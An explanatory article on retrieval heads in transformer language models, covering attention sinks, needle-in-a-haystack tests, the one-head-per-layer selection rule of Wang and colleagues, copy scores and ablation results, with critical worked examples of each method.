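# Context retrieval heads in transformers

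## How does a language model read the text a user gives it?

Each layer of a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, contains many attention heads, parallel units that take information from earlier tokens and add it to the current position. A layer's context retrieval head is the one that gives the user's text the most attention when the model produces the first token of its answer. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) used this definition in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning* to study why chat models lose some of their ability to answer from a document the user supplies. The wider term "retrieval head" covers any head that some test shows to fetch relevant information from the input.

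### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens, which can be words, fragments of words, or punctuation marks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes models in which a name such as "Ralph" is one token when a space comes before it and two tokens ("R" and "alph") when none does. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logits determine the probability of each candidate for the next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the token after that.

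Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers called its embedding. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention part followed by a feed-forward part. Each part adds its result to the vector instead of overwriting it, so the vector at any depth equals the token's embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the residual stream at the final position into logits.

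The feed-forward layers process each position separately, as in the original transformer (Vaswani et al., 2017, *Attention Is All You Need*), so information can move between positions only through attention. If a fact in a user's document affects the first token of the answer, at least one attention head moved it there, and possibly several did so in sequence.

A model has many heads that could be retrieval heads. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models Bayram examined in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026), has 1,024 heads, with 32 in each of its 32 layers. Qwen2.5-7B has 784. Vaswani and colleagues described the model as joining the results of a layer's heads end to end and multiplying them by a single output matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is equivalent to a sum, in which each head multiplies its result by its own slice of the matrix and adds the product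 to the residual stream. It therefore makes sense to talk about the contribution of one head, or to remove one head.

### Where a head reads and what it writes

A head begins by multiplying the residual stream by three learned matrices. At the current position $t$ this gives a query vector $q_t$, and at every position $j$ up to and including $t$ it gives a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. The attention weight from position $t$ to position $j$ is a softmax of query-key products:

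$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{\exp\left(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp\left(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, 64 in the original transformer and 128 in the models Bayram studied. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ stops the products from growing with the length of the vectors. The sum runs only over positions up to $t$ because a mask removes later tokens. The weights are never negative and always add up to 1. If three tokens have scaled products of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

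The head then averages the value vectors with these weights and passes the result through its output matrix $W_O$:

$$h_t = W_O \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{t,j}\, v_j$$

An attention head's queries and keys determine where it reads, and its value vectors and output matrix determine what it then writes into the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues call these the QK circuit and the OV circuit, respectively. A researcher who records only a model's attention weights learns where each head reads, but not what it writes.

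A head can give a large attention weight to relevant words and still contribute almost nothing to the answer. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) illustrates this with a passage that connects a person called Yuki with the Eiffel Tower and a question whose answer is "Yuki". One head puts a weight of 0.30 on "Eiffel Tower", but its output points in a direction that barely affects the score for "Yuki". Another head puts a weight of only 0.08 there but raises that score by 1.3. A head's logit contribution is the amount by which its output directly raises or lowers a given token's score.

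Attention weights also need careful interpretation because, by the middle of the network, the residual stream at a word's position holds more than that word. Heads in earlier layers have added information from other positions. A large weight on "Tower" means that the head took information from that position, which may include information about the rest of the sentence.

### Attention mass and attention sinks

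Studies of long documents seldom follow single weights. They add up the weights that a head gives to a chosen group of tokens, and the total is the head's attention mass on that group:

$$m_S = \sum_{j \in S} \alpha_{t,j}$$

If $S$ contains all of the user's tokens, a mass of 0.35 means that 35% of the head's attention is on the user's text, but it doesn't show which tokens receive that attention. The 0.35 could all be on the single sentence that contains the answer, or it could be spread evenly over 4,000 tokens, with less than 0.0001 on each.

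Much of the remaining attention usually goes to the first token of the input, whatever that token is. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads. Such a token is an attention sink, a term the survey reserves for tokens that receive a lot of attention but carry little information.

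The term "attention sink" comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), which studied how to save memory during long conversations. Storing only the most recent tokens saves memory, but *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes how the model's prediction error jumps by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens are dropped. Keeping just the first four tokens as well prevents this.

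The usual explanation is that the attention weights must add up to 1, so a head whose query matches nothing in the text still has to put its attention somewhere. Elhage and colleagues observed that such heads use certain tokens as a resting position, and that the value vectors there are small, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. The 2023 project gave this some experimental support by training two models of 160 million parameters under identical conditions, except that one had a dedicated extra token at the start of every training sample. In that model, heads across the layers concentrated on the dedicated token and attended less to the other initial tokens, so this concentration of attention evidently does not depend on the meaning of the first word. The experiment does not rule out another explanation, that the model stores information at the sink for later use.

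Attention sinks complicate any measure based on attention mass. Low mass on the user's text may only mean that a head is inactive. High mass can also be misleading. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found, across 11 model families, additional sinks that arise mainly in middle layers, last for a varying number of layers, and draw a smaller but still significant share of attention. When one of these sinks is in the user's turn, it inflates the mass on user tokens even though the head has retrieved nothing useful.

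### Whose tokens are they?

Before a message reaches a chat model, software wraps it in a chat template, a set of special markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's. The markers are scarce in the general text used in the first stage of training, so the model has to learn them during instruction fine-tuning, a later stage that uses example conversations. The table shows a short invented prompt in the order the model receives it.

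| Piece of the input | Content | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning-of-sequence token | A special token with no text of its own | Beginning-of-sequence token |
| Role marker | Signals that the user's text starts | Chat template |
| Supplied context | "The library closes at six on Fridays." | User tokens |
| Question | "When does the library close on Fridays?" | User tokens |
| Role marker | Signals that the assistant's text starts | Chat template |
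| Answer so far | "The library closes at" | Assistant tokens |

User tokens include both the question and the context, so a head can place high attention mass on them by attending only to the question. The main attention sink tends to form at the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which Wang and colleagues count separately from the other groups. Assistant tokens are usually absent when an answer starts. In their main tests, however, Wang and colleagues supplied the opening words of the answer, so the input already contained some assistant tokens when the model produced its first token.

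### Supplied text, remembered text and the needle test

The library's closing time can come only from the supplied context. A model needs no context to say which country Paris is in, because training has stored the answer in its weights. Most real questions fall between these cases. A correct answer does not show which source the model used, because a model may answer from its weights even when its input includes a document about Paris.

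The needle test (also needle-in-a-haystack, NIH or NIAH) is meant to close off the second route. A tester hides a short statement, the needle, in a long stretch of irrelevant text, the haystack, and asks the model a question that the needle answers. In the best-known version, the needle is a statement that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. Testers repeat the test with haystacks of different lengths and with the needle at different depths. Wang and colleagues used 20 lengths and 20 depths, for 400 tests per model. They measured recall, the share of the needle's keywords that appear in the output, so an answer that mentions the sandwich but not the park gets partial credit.

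How well the test isolates retrieval depends on the needle. Models already know a good deal about San Francisco, so Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, inspected model outputs by hand to make sure that the models could not answer the questions from existing knowledge. Bayram went further and hid a passphrase of five random letters and digits, new for every sample. A model could not have learned it in training and has almost no chance of guessing it.

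When Wu and colleagues disabled the heads they had identified as retrieval heads, the model recommended the Golden Gate Bridge, a fluent and plausible answer with no basis in the haystack. They also looked at failures that occurred with every head intact. When the model invented an answer, the retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the input, the sink. In other cases the heads were active but attended to the wrong part of the haystack, and the model extracted the wrong information.

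### Switching heads off

Attention weights show what a head did during a run, but not whether the answer depended on that head. To test this, researchers use ablation, which means disabling a component and seeing what the model can no longer do. The simplest method is to multiply a head's output by zero, but this can give later layers input unlike any they received in training, and the resulting damage may have little to do with the head's function. Gema and colleagues instead replaced each selected head's query with an average query, computed beforehand from 50 trials, so that the head still operated but no longer responded to the current text.

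Any such experiment needs a comparison with randomly chosen heads, because a model might fail a needle test simply from losing so many heads. When Bayram masked the 87 heads that his detector had picked out, accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.00. Masking 87 random heads did not change accuracy, so the number of missing heads cannot explain the collapse. Random heads may still differ from the selected ones in other ways, such as which layers they are in. For a finer experiment on parts of heads, Bayram drew his comparison heads from matching layers.

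Gema and colleagues also tested the ablated models on factual questions and simple sums, which require no retrieval from a long text, and performance stayed at its normal level. If it had fallen too, the ablation would have shown that the heads matter to the model in general, but not that they matter for retrieval in particular.

A null result is harder to interpret, because a head whose removal changes nothing may still have contributed to the output if other heads can take over for it. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, heads in later layers compensate by starting to attend to it. When they held the other heads' attention fixed in Claude 3.5 Haiku, they needed to alter fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect.

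### Induction heads

The search for retrieval heads grew out of work by Elhage and colleagues, who studied small transformers with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers and found heads that continue repeated sequences. If the text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again, these induction heads raise the score of B as the next token.

An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer. In a sentence that Kamath and colleagues later used, "Aunt Sally" occurs once and the text breaks off after a second "Aunt". The earlier head attends from each token to the one before it, and so adds to the position of "Sally" the information that "Aunt" came just before. At the second "Aunt", the induction head's query matches keys with that information, so the head attends to "Sally" and raises the score for "Sally" as the next token. If the text has no earlier match, the induction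 head attends to the first token and does nothing. Elhage and colleagues confirmed this account on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of language doesn't help.

The matching is more complicated in a large model. Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku also responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When they removed the aunt-or-uncle signal from the keys, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead.

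Induction heads respond when the current token has appeared earlier in the text. But a question about a document may share few words with the sentence that answers it, and that sentence may be thousands of tokens back. Wu and colleagues reasoned that other heads might copy text conditionally, depending on the question. They looked for these heads using a copy score, which counts how often the token a head attends to most is in the needle (the text containing the answer) and is also the token the model is producing.

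## How is one context retrieval head chosen in each layer?

A researcher can compute a copy score only for text with a known needle. Wang and colleagues' rule, given in an appendix, needs only a record of which tokens belong to the user, so it works on any conversation. This includes those in the paper's three fine-tuning datasets, which together contain about a million instructions and no labels for the relevant passages.

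### The rule, step by step

The rule looks at attention from the last position of the input, where the model computes the scores for its first answer token. In each layer, the context retrieval head is the head with the largest attention mass on user tokens from that position:

$$h^*_l = \underset{h \in H_l}{\arg\max} \sum_{j \in U} \alpha^{(l,h)}_{n,j}$$

Here $H_l$ is the set of heads in layer $l$, $n$ is the last position of the input, $U$ is the set of positions that hold user tokens, and $\alpha^{(l,h)}_{n,j}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to position $j$. The "arg max" selects the head with the largest sum.

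The calculation takes four steps:

1. Assemble the input and mark the positions of the user's tokens. If the prompt has no chat template, mark the words that would have been in the user's turn.
2. Run the model over the input once, and keep each head's attention weights from the last position.
3. For each head, add up the weights at the marked positions.
4. In each layer, keep the head with the largest total.

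In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, such as Llama-3.1-8B, this rule selects 32 of the 1,024 heads. It selects exactly one per layer, even if several heads in that layer retrieve information or none do.

### Why one head and not an average?

Wang and colleagues use a single head in each layer because different heads can have very different functions and, citing Wu and colleagues, the heads that retrieve from the context may be sparse. Averaging over all the heads in a layer would mostly reflect heads that do something else.

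Averaging over all the heads in a layer can hide a large change in one of them. Suppose one head in a layer of 32 puts 0.80 of its attention on user tokens in one prompt and 0.20 in another, while the other 31 heads stay at 0.10. That head's attention to user tokens falls by three quarters, but the layer's average only falls from 0.12 to 0.10.

Work on a related problem, finding which earlier tokens influenced a model's output, also provides evidence against averaging. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) notes that attention weights averaged across heads have proved unreliable for this. Its method treats each head's weights as a separate feature and learns how to combine them, using experiments that remove earlier tokens and measure the effect on the output. It performs about as well as approaches that require many such removals for every new text.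 This supports treating heads separately, but because the method combines heads instead of choosing the one with the most attention, it leaves open whether the head with the largest total is the right one to keep.

### A worked example with four heads

The table shows where each of the four heads in a hypothetical layer attends from the last position during a needle test. The tester has supplied the opening words of the answer. User tokens are the question, the needle and the other context.

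| Head | First token | Response prefix | Question | Needle | Other context | All user tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

Head A attends to the attention sink, and head B attends mostly to the words just before the answer. Head C gives more than half of its attention to the needle, while head D attends to the irrelevant text around it.

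The rule picks D because 0.85 is larger than 0.65, but someone looking for a retrieval head would clearly want C out of the four.

The choice of head also depends on the response prefix. Suppose that B simply attends to the nearest text. Without the prefix, that is the end of the user's turn (or, with a chat template, the role marker after it). If the 0.70 of its attention that B gave to the prefix moves to the question, B's total on user tokens rises to 0.90 and B becomes the context retrieval head, even though it gives no attention to the needle. Wang and colleagues used a prefix in their main needle tests but not when they evaluated the models they had fine-tuned themselves, so the two kinds of prompt could select different heads.

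### Attention to the wrong part of the user's text

The rule selects D because it counts attention to every user token equally. As an extreme example, in a 4,000-token prompt with 3,980 user tokens, 20 of which form the needle, a head that spread its attention evenly would have a mass of 0.995 on user tokens and 0.005 on the needle. It would score higher than almost any head that had retrieved the needle, although it has no preference for any part of the text. Attention sinks make perfectly even attention unlikely in practice, but a long document can still raise a head's total without any retrieval.

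Real heads can also have a high total without attending to the evidence. *Sentinel* (2025) shortens long contexts by using a simple classifier on attention weights to judge which parts matter. The paper reports where seven heads of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct place their attention, averaged over 100 examples from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset with labelled supporting sentences. One head in layer 21 put 0.98 of its attention on the question, 0.01 on unrelated context and 0.00 on the supporting sentences. Its total on user tokens is 0.99, so another head in that layer could exceed it by only about 0.01. Two other heads, in layers 3 and 14, put 0.84 and 0.85 on the question and at most 0.03 on the supporting sentences.

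These seven heads show that a head can give almost all of its attention to the user's turn without attending to the evidence. They don't show how often the rule would choose such a head, because all seven had negative weights in the probe and so aren't a representative sample.

One possible remedy is to leave the question out of the total. *Information Abundance Paradox* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026), a study of how fine-tuning with documents in the prompt changes a model's reliance on context, counted only attention to the documents. It then reported the largest value among the heads in each layer, because earlier work suggested that retrieval is concentrated in a few specialised heads. Leaving out the question would rule out the head in layer 21 of the Qwen model, but it would not change the result in the four-head example, because without the question D still has 0.75 and C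 has 0.60.

A rule can favour C only if the relevant passage is labelled. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) uses such labels to rank what it calls contextual heads by their attention to the relevant passage. On that measure C scores 0.55 and D scores 0.02. In the paper's experiments, increasing the top 20 heads' attention to the relevant passage raised the share of exactly correct answers to as high as 0.916, and decreasing it lowered the share to as low as 0.320. The method requires someone to label the relevant passage in every example, so it can't be used for most ordinary conversations.

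A head may attend to irrelevant parts of a document because the user's turn contains a secondary sink, of the kind described earlier. It may also attend to distant function tokens (words such as "the" and "of"). *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) examined all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on windows of 2,048 tokens and sorted their attention into twelve operations according to where the attended token lay, such as the previous token or a token that continues a repeated sequence. Excluding sinks, 17.3% of attention went to function tokens at least 65 tokens back, which fitted none of the twelve operations. In a prompt that consists mainly of a user's document, most of that attention would count towards the total on user tokens. The paper also found that most heads mix several operations, so even a head that does retrieve may owe part of its total to something else.

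### What the head writes, and whether the layer retrieves

Even if the rule had picked C, the choice would rest only on attention weights, because the formula leaves out the head's output. C could give the needle 0.55 of its attention and barely change the score of the correct next token, like the "Eiffel Tower" head in Gema and colleagues' example. Testing whether C affects that score requires measuring the head's output or ablating the head.

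The rule also sets no minimum total. If the highest total in some early layer is 0.15, the head with that total becomes the layer's context retrieval head, just as a head with 0.85 might in a middle layer. But layers differ in how well their heads find evidence. *AttnComp* (2025) tested three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on LooGLE, a set of long articles with questions and labelled evidence sentences. It measured how much attention each head gave to the evidence for each question, and found that heads in the middle layers were particularly good at picking it out. Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B with relevant documents in the prompt. The resulting model gave more attention to context than a version fine-tuned without documents, and this increase was also concentrated in the middle layers.

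These results support applying the rule in a middle layer, but they give less reason to expect that the heads it selects in the earliest and latest layers retrieve anything.

Some work on models that read both images and text chooses a layer first, then heads within it. *InterRVOS* (2025), which trains models to pick out objects in videos from a description, finds the layer whose heads give the most attention to image tokens on average. It then keeps the four heads in that layer that give these tokens the most attention, rather than one head from every layer. In its 4-billion-parameter model, these were heads 13, 12, 14 and 6 of layer 33. This selection measures how much attention the heads give to the image, not whether they attend to the relevant part of it. The training is meant to correct this by supervising the selected heads' attention directly.

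### Three uses of the rule

Wang and colleagues used the rule for visualisation, for steering and for scoring training data, and the choice of head worked differently each time.

| Purpose | Layers | When the choice is made | Attention measured from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visualising attention | Layer 15 | Afresh for each prompt | Last input token |
| Steering attention | Every layer | Once, from one sampled needle prompt | Last input token of that prompt |
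| Scoring training data | Layer 15 | For each response token, according to the formula | Each response token |

The visualisation compares attention with and without a chat template. It uses a head from layer 15, selected separately for each prompt, and averages the results over 400 needle tests. The averages may therefore combine several heads, each selected for some of the prompts, so they do not describe a single component that a researcher could ablate.

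Selection could also explain some of the fall in attention that Wang and colleagues report, because they chose each head by its attention without the template. For example, two heads might have masses on user tokens of 0.60 and 0.50 without the template, and 0.50 and 0.60 with it. The template makes no difference on average. But choosing without the template would select the first head, whose mass falls by 0.10 when the template is added, while choosing with it would select the second, whose mass rises by 0.10. Repeating the comparison with heads chosen with the template present would show how much of the reported fall comes from selection.

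Steering required a fixed set of heads, so they used one needle prompt to find the winning head in each layer and steered all of these heads together. Because that prompt has only one length and one needle position, the set may include heads that would not have won on another prompt. They also tried steering on two reading-comprehension tests, but describe no separate selection for those tests.

The choice of head matters a good deal. Suppose steering cuts a head's weights on all non-user tokens to a tenth, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. In head C, this raises the needle's share of attention from 0.55 to 0.80. In head D, it raises that share only from 0.02 to 0.023, and nearly all of the extra attention goes to irrelevant text.

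One way to check a fixed choice of head is to count how often each head has the highest attention score. *ILRe* (2025), another method for compressing contexts, did a similar count for a long-context version of Llama-3.1-8B, recording which heads had the maximum attention in a 128,000-token retrieval task. Repeating the count over Wang and colleagues' 400 needle prompts, using total attention to user tokens, would show whether the heads they steered regularly scored highest.

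### The data score can switch heads

The score for training data estimates how much a response depends on what the user wrote. For a response $Y$ and all the user's text so far, $X$, the formula is:

$$s(Y) = \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{y \in Y} \; \max_{h \in H} \; \sum_{x \in X} \alpha^{(h)}_{y,x}$$

For each token of the response, the score takes the largest attention mass that any head places on the user's text, then averages these maxima over the response. Wang and colleagues treat a response as context-dependent if its score is above 0.6. They define $H$ as all the model's heads, but compute the score only in layer 15 to save time.

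Since the maximum sits inside the average, a different head can supply the value at each token. Take two heads and a response of three tokens, again with invented numbers:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head C | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Head D | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Larger of the two | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Neither head's average reaches the threshold of 0.6, but the score does. The average of the maxima can never be lower than the best single head's average, and the gap grows when the maxima come from different heads. The appendix instead describes selecting the layer-15 head for each input prompt and then calculating the score. If that means one fixed head per prompt, the score here would be 0.58 and the response would fail.

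Uzunoglu and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by reversing the order. They first average each head's attention over all answer tokens and examples, then take the largest value in the layer, so each layer's value comes from one identifiable head. However, a head that retrieves strongly for a few tokens and otherwise attends to the sink will have a low average.

Of the three uses, the data score is the most prominent in the later version of the work. Wang and colleagues first posted the paper in November 2024 and last revised it in February 2025, and the NeurIPS machine-learning conference published a version later that year. One abstract from before the conference presents the visualisation and the steering as evidence linking chat templates to the loss of context awareness. The conference abstract omits both but keeps the metric for finding context-dependent examples, and it traces the bias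 to training samples in which the response barely relies on the user's instruction. Abstracts are short, so the omission doesn't mean that Wang and colleagues withdrew the earlier results.

### Do different layers give the same answer?

Computing the score in layer 15 alone is safe only if other layers would select similar training examples. Wang and colleagues tested this with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots. They scored every turn of 500 random ShareGPT conversations in each layer and took each layer's highest-scoring 10% of turns. They measured disagreement between two layers as the proportion of these top turns that did not overlap.

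Disagreement was low among nine middle layers, and they concluded that any of these could be used. ShareGPT has about 3.5 instructions per conversation, so a typical sample of 500 conversations would contain roughly 1,800 turns, with about 180 in each layer's top group. Two groups of that size picked at random would share about 18 turns, a disagreement of 90%, so chance does not explain the low disagreement among these layers.

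The test shows that the middle layers rank conversations in similar ways, but not that their winning heads do the same job or that any of them retrieve the relevant passage. If every middle layer had a winner like head D, whose attention goes to the user's text regardless of relevance, the layers could still agree closely, because they would all give high scores to conversations in which the user's text is long compared with the response. Wang and colleagues found that selected instructions tend to be longer, but many short ones also scored highly, so length cannot be the whole explanation.

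The result also covers only the middle layers of one small model. It doesn't support steering a head in every layer, and it doesn't show that layer 15 is equally suitable in models of different depth. Layer 15 is about two thirds of the way up TinyLlama, which has 22 layers, but close to the middle of a model with 32.

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* found in its census of Mistral-7B that the layers whose heads read distant content were also the layers where the model read a planted item from far back. There is a similar gap in the evidence about individual heads, because the project did not measure whether the same heads did both.

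## How few heads retrieve, and why?

The copy score can show how many heads retrieve, unlike a rule that picks one head from every layer and so fixes the number in advance. Wu and colleagues introduced the score in April 2024, and the machine-learning conference ICLR published a revised version of their paper in 2025. They used then-current models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families, but studies of newer models still use or adapt the score.

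### How the copy score works

A head gets credit for a needle token if its largest attention weight is on that token when the model generates it. The copy score is the share of the needle for which this happens:

$$\text{copy score}(h) = \frac{|g_h|}{|k|}$$

Here $g_h$ is the set of needle tokens that head $h$ copied, and $|k|$ is the number of tokens in the needle.

Suppose the needle has ten tokens and the model repeats all of them. A head whose largest attention weight is on the right token at nine of the ten steps has a copy score of 0.9. If its largest weight at the remaining step is on a neighbouring word in the needle, that step adds nothing to the score, even though the head was attending to the right sentence.

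The copy score depends on which token has the largest weight, not on how large that weight is. In the earlier four-head example, head C gave 0.55 of its attention to the needle and 0.25 to the first token. If C spread the 0.55 evenly over ten needle tokens, each would receive 0.055, the first token would have the largest weight, and C's copy score would be zero. A head with only 0.06 on the correct token would get full credit if all its other weights were smaller.

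Wu and colleagues wrote three needles with matching questions and placed each needle at 10 depths in haystacks of 20 lengths, from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, for about 600 tests per model. They classified a head as a retrieval head if its average score over the tests exceeded 0.1.

Between 45% and 73% of a model's heads scored exactly zero, and another 25% to 52% scored between 0 and 0.1. Only 3% to 6% passed the 0.1 threshold, or roughly 30 to 60 heads in a model with 1,024. Between 0.1% and 0.8% of heads copied more than half of the needle on average. A caption in the 2024 version gives "less than 5%" for this last group, so the two groups' figures are easy to confuse.

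A head can average 0.1 by copying a tenth of the needle in every test or by copying the whole needle in a tenth of the tests. To tell such heads apart, Wu and colleagues also recorded how often each head copied at least one token. In a version of Llama-2-7B with an 80,000-token context, 12 heads did so in every test, as did 36 heads in Yi-6B-200K. Other heads responded only to particular phrases, such as the words about eating a sandwich or the name of the park.

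### Further training keeps the same heads

Developers often train an existing model further to extend its context or turn it into a chat model. Wu and colleagues compared each head's copy score before and after such changes. The correlation was 0.84 between Llama-2-7B and its 80,000-token version, and 0.87 between Qwen1.5-14B and its chat version. It was 0.91 between Mistral-7B and Mixtral, a larger model that probably began as a copy of Mistral-7B with several alternative feed-forward parts in each layer. The original Llama-2-7B had a context of only 4,000 tokens, so the heads that retrieve over long distances were largely in place before any long-context training.

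Between families the correlations were close to zero, from −0.02 to 0.04, which Wu and colleagues attribute to different pretraining. But the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, because the layer adds up their outputs, so head 19 in layer 16 of a Llama model has no counterpart at the same position in a Mistral model. Two families could have equally many retrieval heads doing the same work and still show almost no correlation, unless those heads clustered in the same layers.

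### What a model loses without its retrieval heads

Wu and colleagues then masked heads in order of their copy scores and tested the models on new needles. The 80,000-token Llama's average needle score was 63.6 with its top 20 heads masked, compared with 94.7 with 20 random heads masked. With the top 50 heads masked, about 5% of the total, all three models in this experiment scored below 50. Masking 50 random heads did much less damage.

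Once the heads with copy scores above about 0.4 were removed, the models began to leave out parts of the needle. They invented whole answers only after losing more heads. This gradual failure fits the finding that many heads respond to only part of a needle.

Masking every detected head doesn't always end retrieval either. Bayram's masking experiment reduced OLMo-2's accuracy to zero, but when he repeated it on Qwen2.5-7B, masking all 58 detected heads still left the model answering 58% of the tests correctly, compared with 100% when he masked 58 random heads. Either the detector missed some retrieval heads or other heads took over retrieval when the detected ones were masked.

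Needle tests are artificial, so Wu and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on questions about news articles too recent to be in its training data. GPT-4 wrote each question and its correct answer from a paragraph of an article. They scored the model's answers by F1, which measures how much their wording overlaps with that of the correct answers.

| Heads masked | Retrieval heads | Random heads |
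|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 55.7 |
| 50 | 47.5 | 56.7 |
| 100 | 32.3 | 55.4 |

The paper's reductions of 9.2 and 23.1 are the differences between the two columns. Both are large, but a model without its 100 highest-scoring heads still had more than half of its original F1. Answering a question about an article evidently depends less on these heads than repeating a needle does.

Retrieval heads also matter in chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out the steps to an answer. Wu and colleagues tested this on exam questions (MMLU), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and questions that combine several facts (MuSiQue). Masking either retrieval heads or random heads made little difference when the model gave only an answer, but masking retrieval heads markedly lowered performance when it wrote out its reasoning. In typical errors, the model missed information in the question and made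 something up. They argue that each written step has to refer back to the question or to earlier steps, while a direct answer can come from knowledge stored in the feed-forward layers.

### A different dozen heads at every token

The copy score averages over all the tokens in an answer. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, looked at one token at a time. They called a head active at a step if its most attended token was in the needle and matched the token the model was about to generate. Their needles contained a "magic word", a random identifier made of letters and digits.

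In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads were active at an average step, but 238 were active at least once. The set changed quickly between consecutive tokens. Lin and colleagues divided the number of heads active at both tokens by the number active at either, and got 0.28. If each set had 13 heads, the two would share about six.

They then compared the active heads with a fixed list of the 20 heads that retrieve most on average. The overlap was 0.35, and it dropped to 0.12 with a fixed list of 100 heads. They concluded that the active heads aren't simply drawn from a somewhat larger fixed pool.

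Their own numbers support the opposite conclusion. A set of 13 heads can share at most 13 with a list of 100, so the overlap could not have been much above 0.13. The two sets together contain at least 100 heads, so an average overlap of 0.1236 requires an average of at least 12.4 shared heads per step. If both averages cover the same steps, about 95% of the active heads were on the fixed list. The last column of the table shows the result of this calculation for all five models.

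| Model | Total heads | Active per step | Active at least once | Active heads on the fixed list of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 13.0 | 238 (23%) | At least 12.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 9.7 | 149 (22%) | At least 9.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 20.2 | 415 (36%) | At least 18.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,600 | 6.2 | 172 (11%) | At least 6.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 768 | 6.1 | 176 (23%) | At least 6.1 |

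Llama-3.1-8B seems to have a stable pool of about 100 retrieval heads, about a tenth of its heads, with a different dozen of them copying each token. Another 138 or so heads were active at some point, but most of them must have been active only rarely.

Lin and colleagues also ran ablations. At each step they ran the model once to find the active heads, discarded the result, and ran the step again with those heads masked. Accuracy collapsed at nearly every haystack length and needle depth, falling far more than when they masked the same average number of heads from the fixed list or at random. In another experiment with haystacks of 5,000 tokens, masking up to 20 active heads per step reduced accuracy from 1.0 to 0.0. Once five or more were masked, an average of 4.5 to 7 heads from the fixed top 20 started copying at the peak of an answer, but this didn't restore accuracy.

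They conclude from this that the active heads are irreplaceable. The experiment does show that the other heads can't fully make up for the loss, but it doesn't show that the other heads contribute little. The comparison favours the active heads because the experimenters chose them for copying the right token at that step, whereas a fixed list of the same size always includes some idle heads. The scoring was also strict, since one wrong character in the identifier counted as a complete failure.

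A further claim is that the model plans its retrieval. The final layer's output correlated with the pattern of active heads at 0.966 for the same step, 0.931 for the next and 0.915 for the one after. A small neural network trained to identify the active heads from the same step's output reached an F1 of 0.83. The network's result can't show planning, because the final layer's output is computed after every head has run. The correlations with later steps are better evidence, but they may partly reflect the fixed format of the needles, since an output that encodes how much of the identifier the model has written would help to predict which heads will be active next. However, a similar correlation on HotpotQA, where answers vary, suggests that format isn't the whole explanation.

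In practice, a fixed list of heads did almost as well as choosing heads afresh each time. In a question-answering test where five heads determined which parts of the context the model could see, Llama-3.1-8B got 45.6% of answers exactly right when a network chose the heads each time and 39.8% with a fixed five. In three other models the network's advantage was 1.6 percentage points or less, and in Llama-3.2-3B the fixed heads did better by 4.4 points. With ten heads, the network's advantage in Llama-3.1-8B shrank to 0.6 points.

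### What the heads do on ordinary prose

Needle tests show which heads can retrieve, but not how often a model needs them to. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* surveyed the heads of Mistral-7B using 100 excerpts from four novels, with no questions. It classified 1,005 of the 1,024 heads as diffuse, meaning no single operation dominated their attention. For the median head, the largest of the twelve operations accounted for only 23% of the attention that didn't go to sinks.

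The project labelled each head by its largest operation. For 490 heads, nearly half, that operation was reading distant content, meaning content words at least 65 tokens back. Another 214 attended mainly to the previous token, and 208 to tokens between 17 and 64 back.

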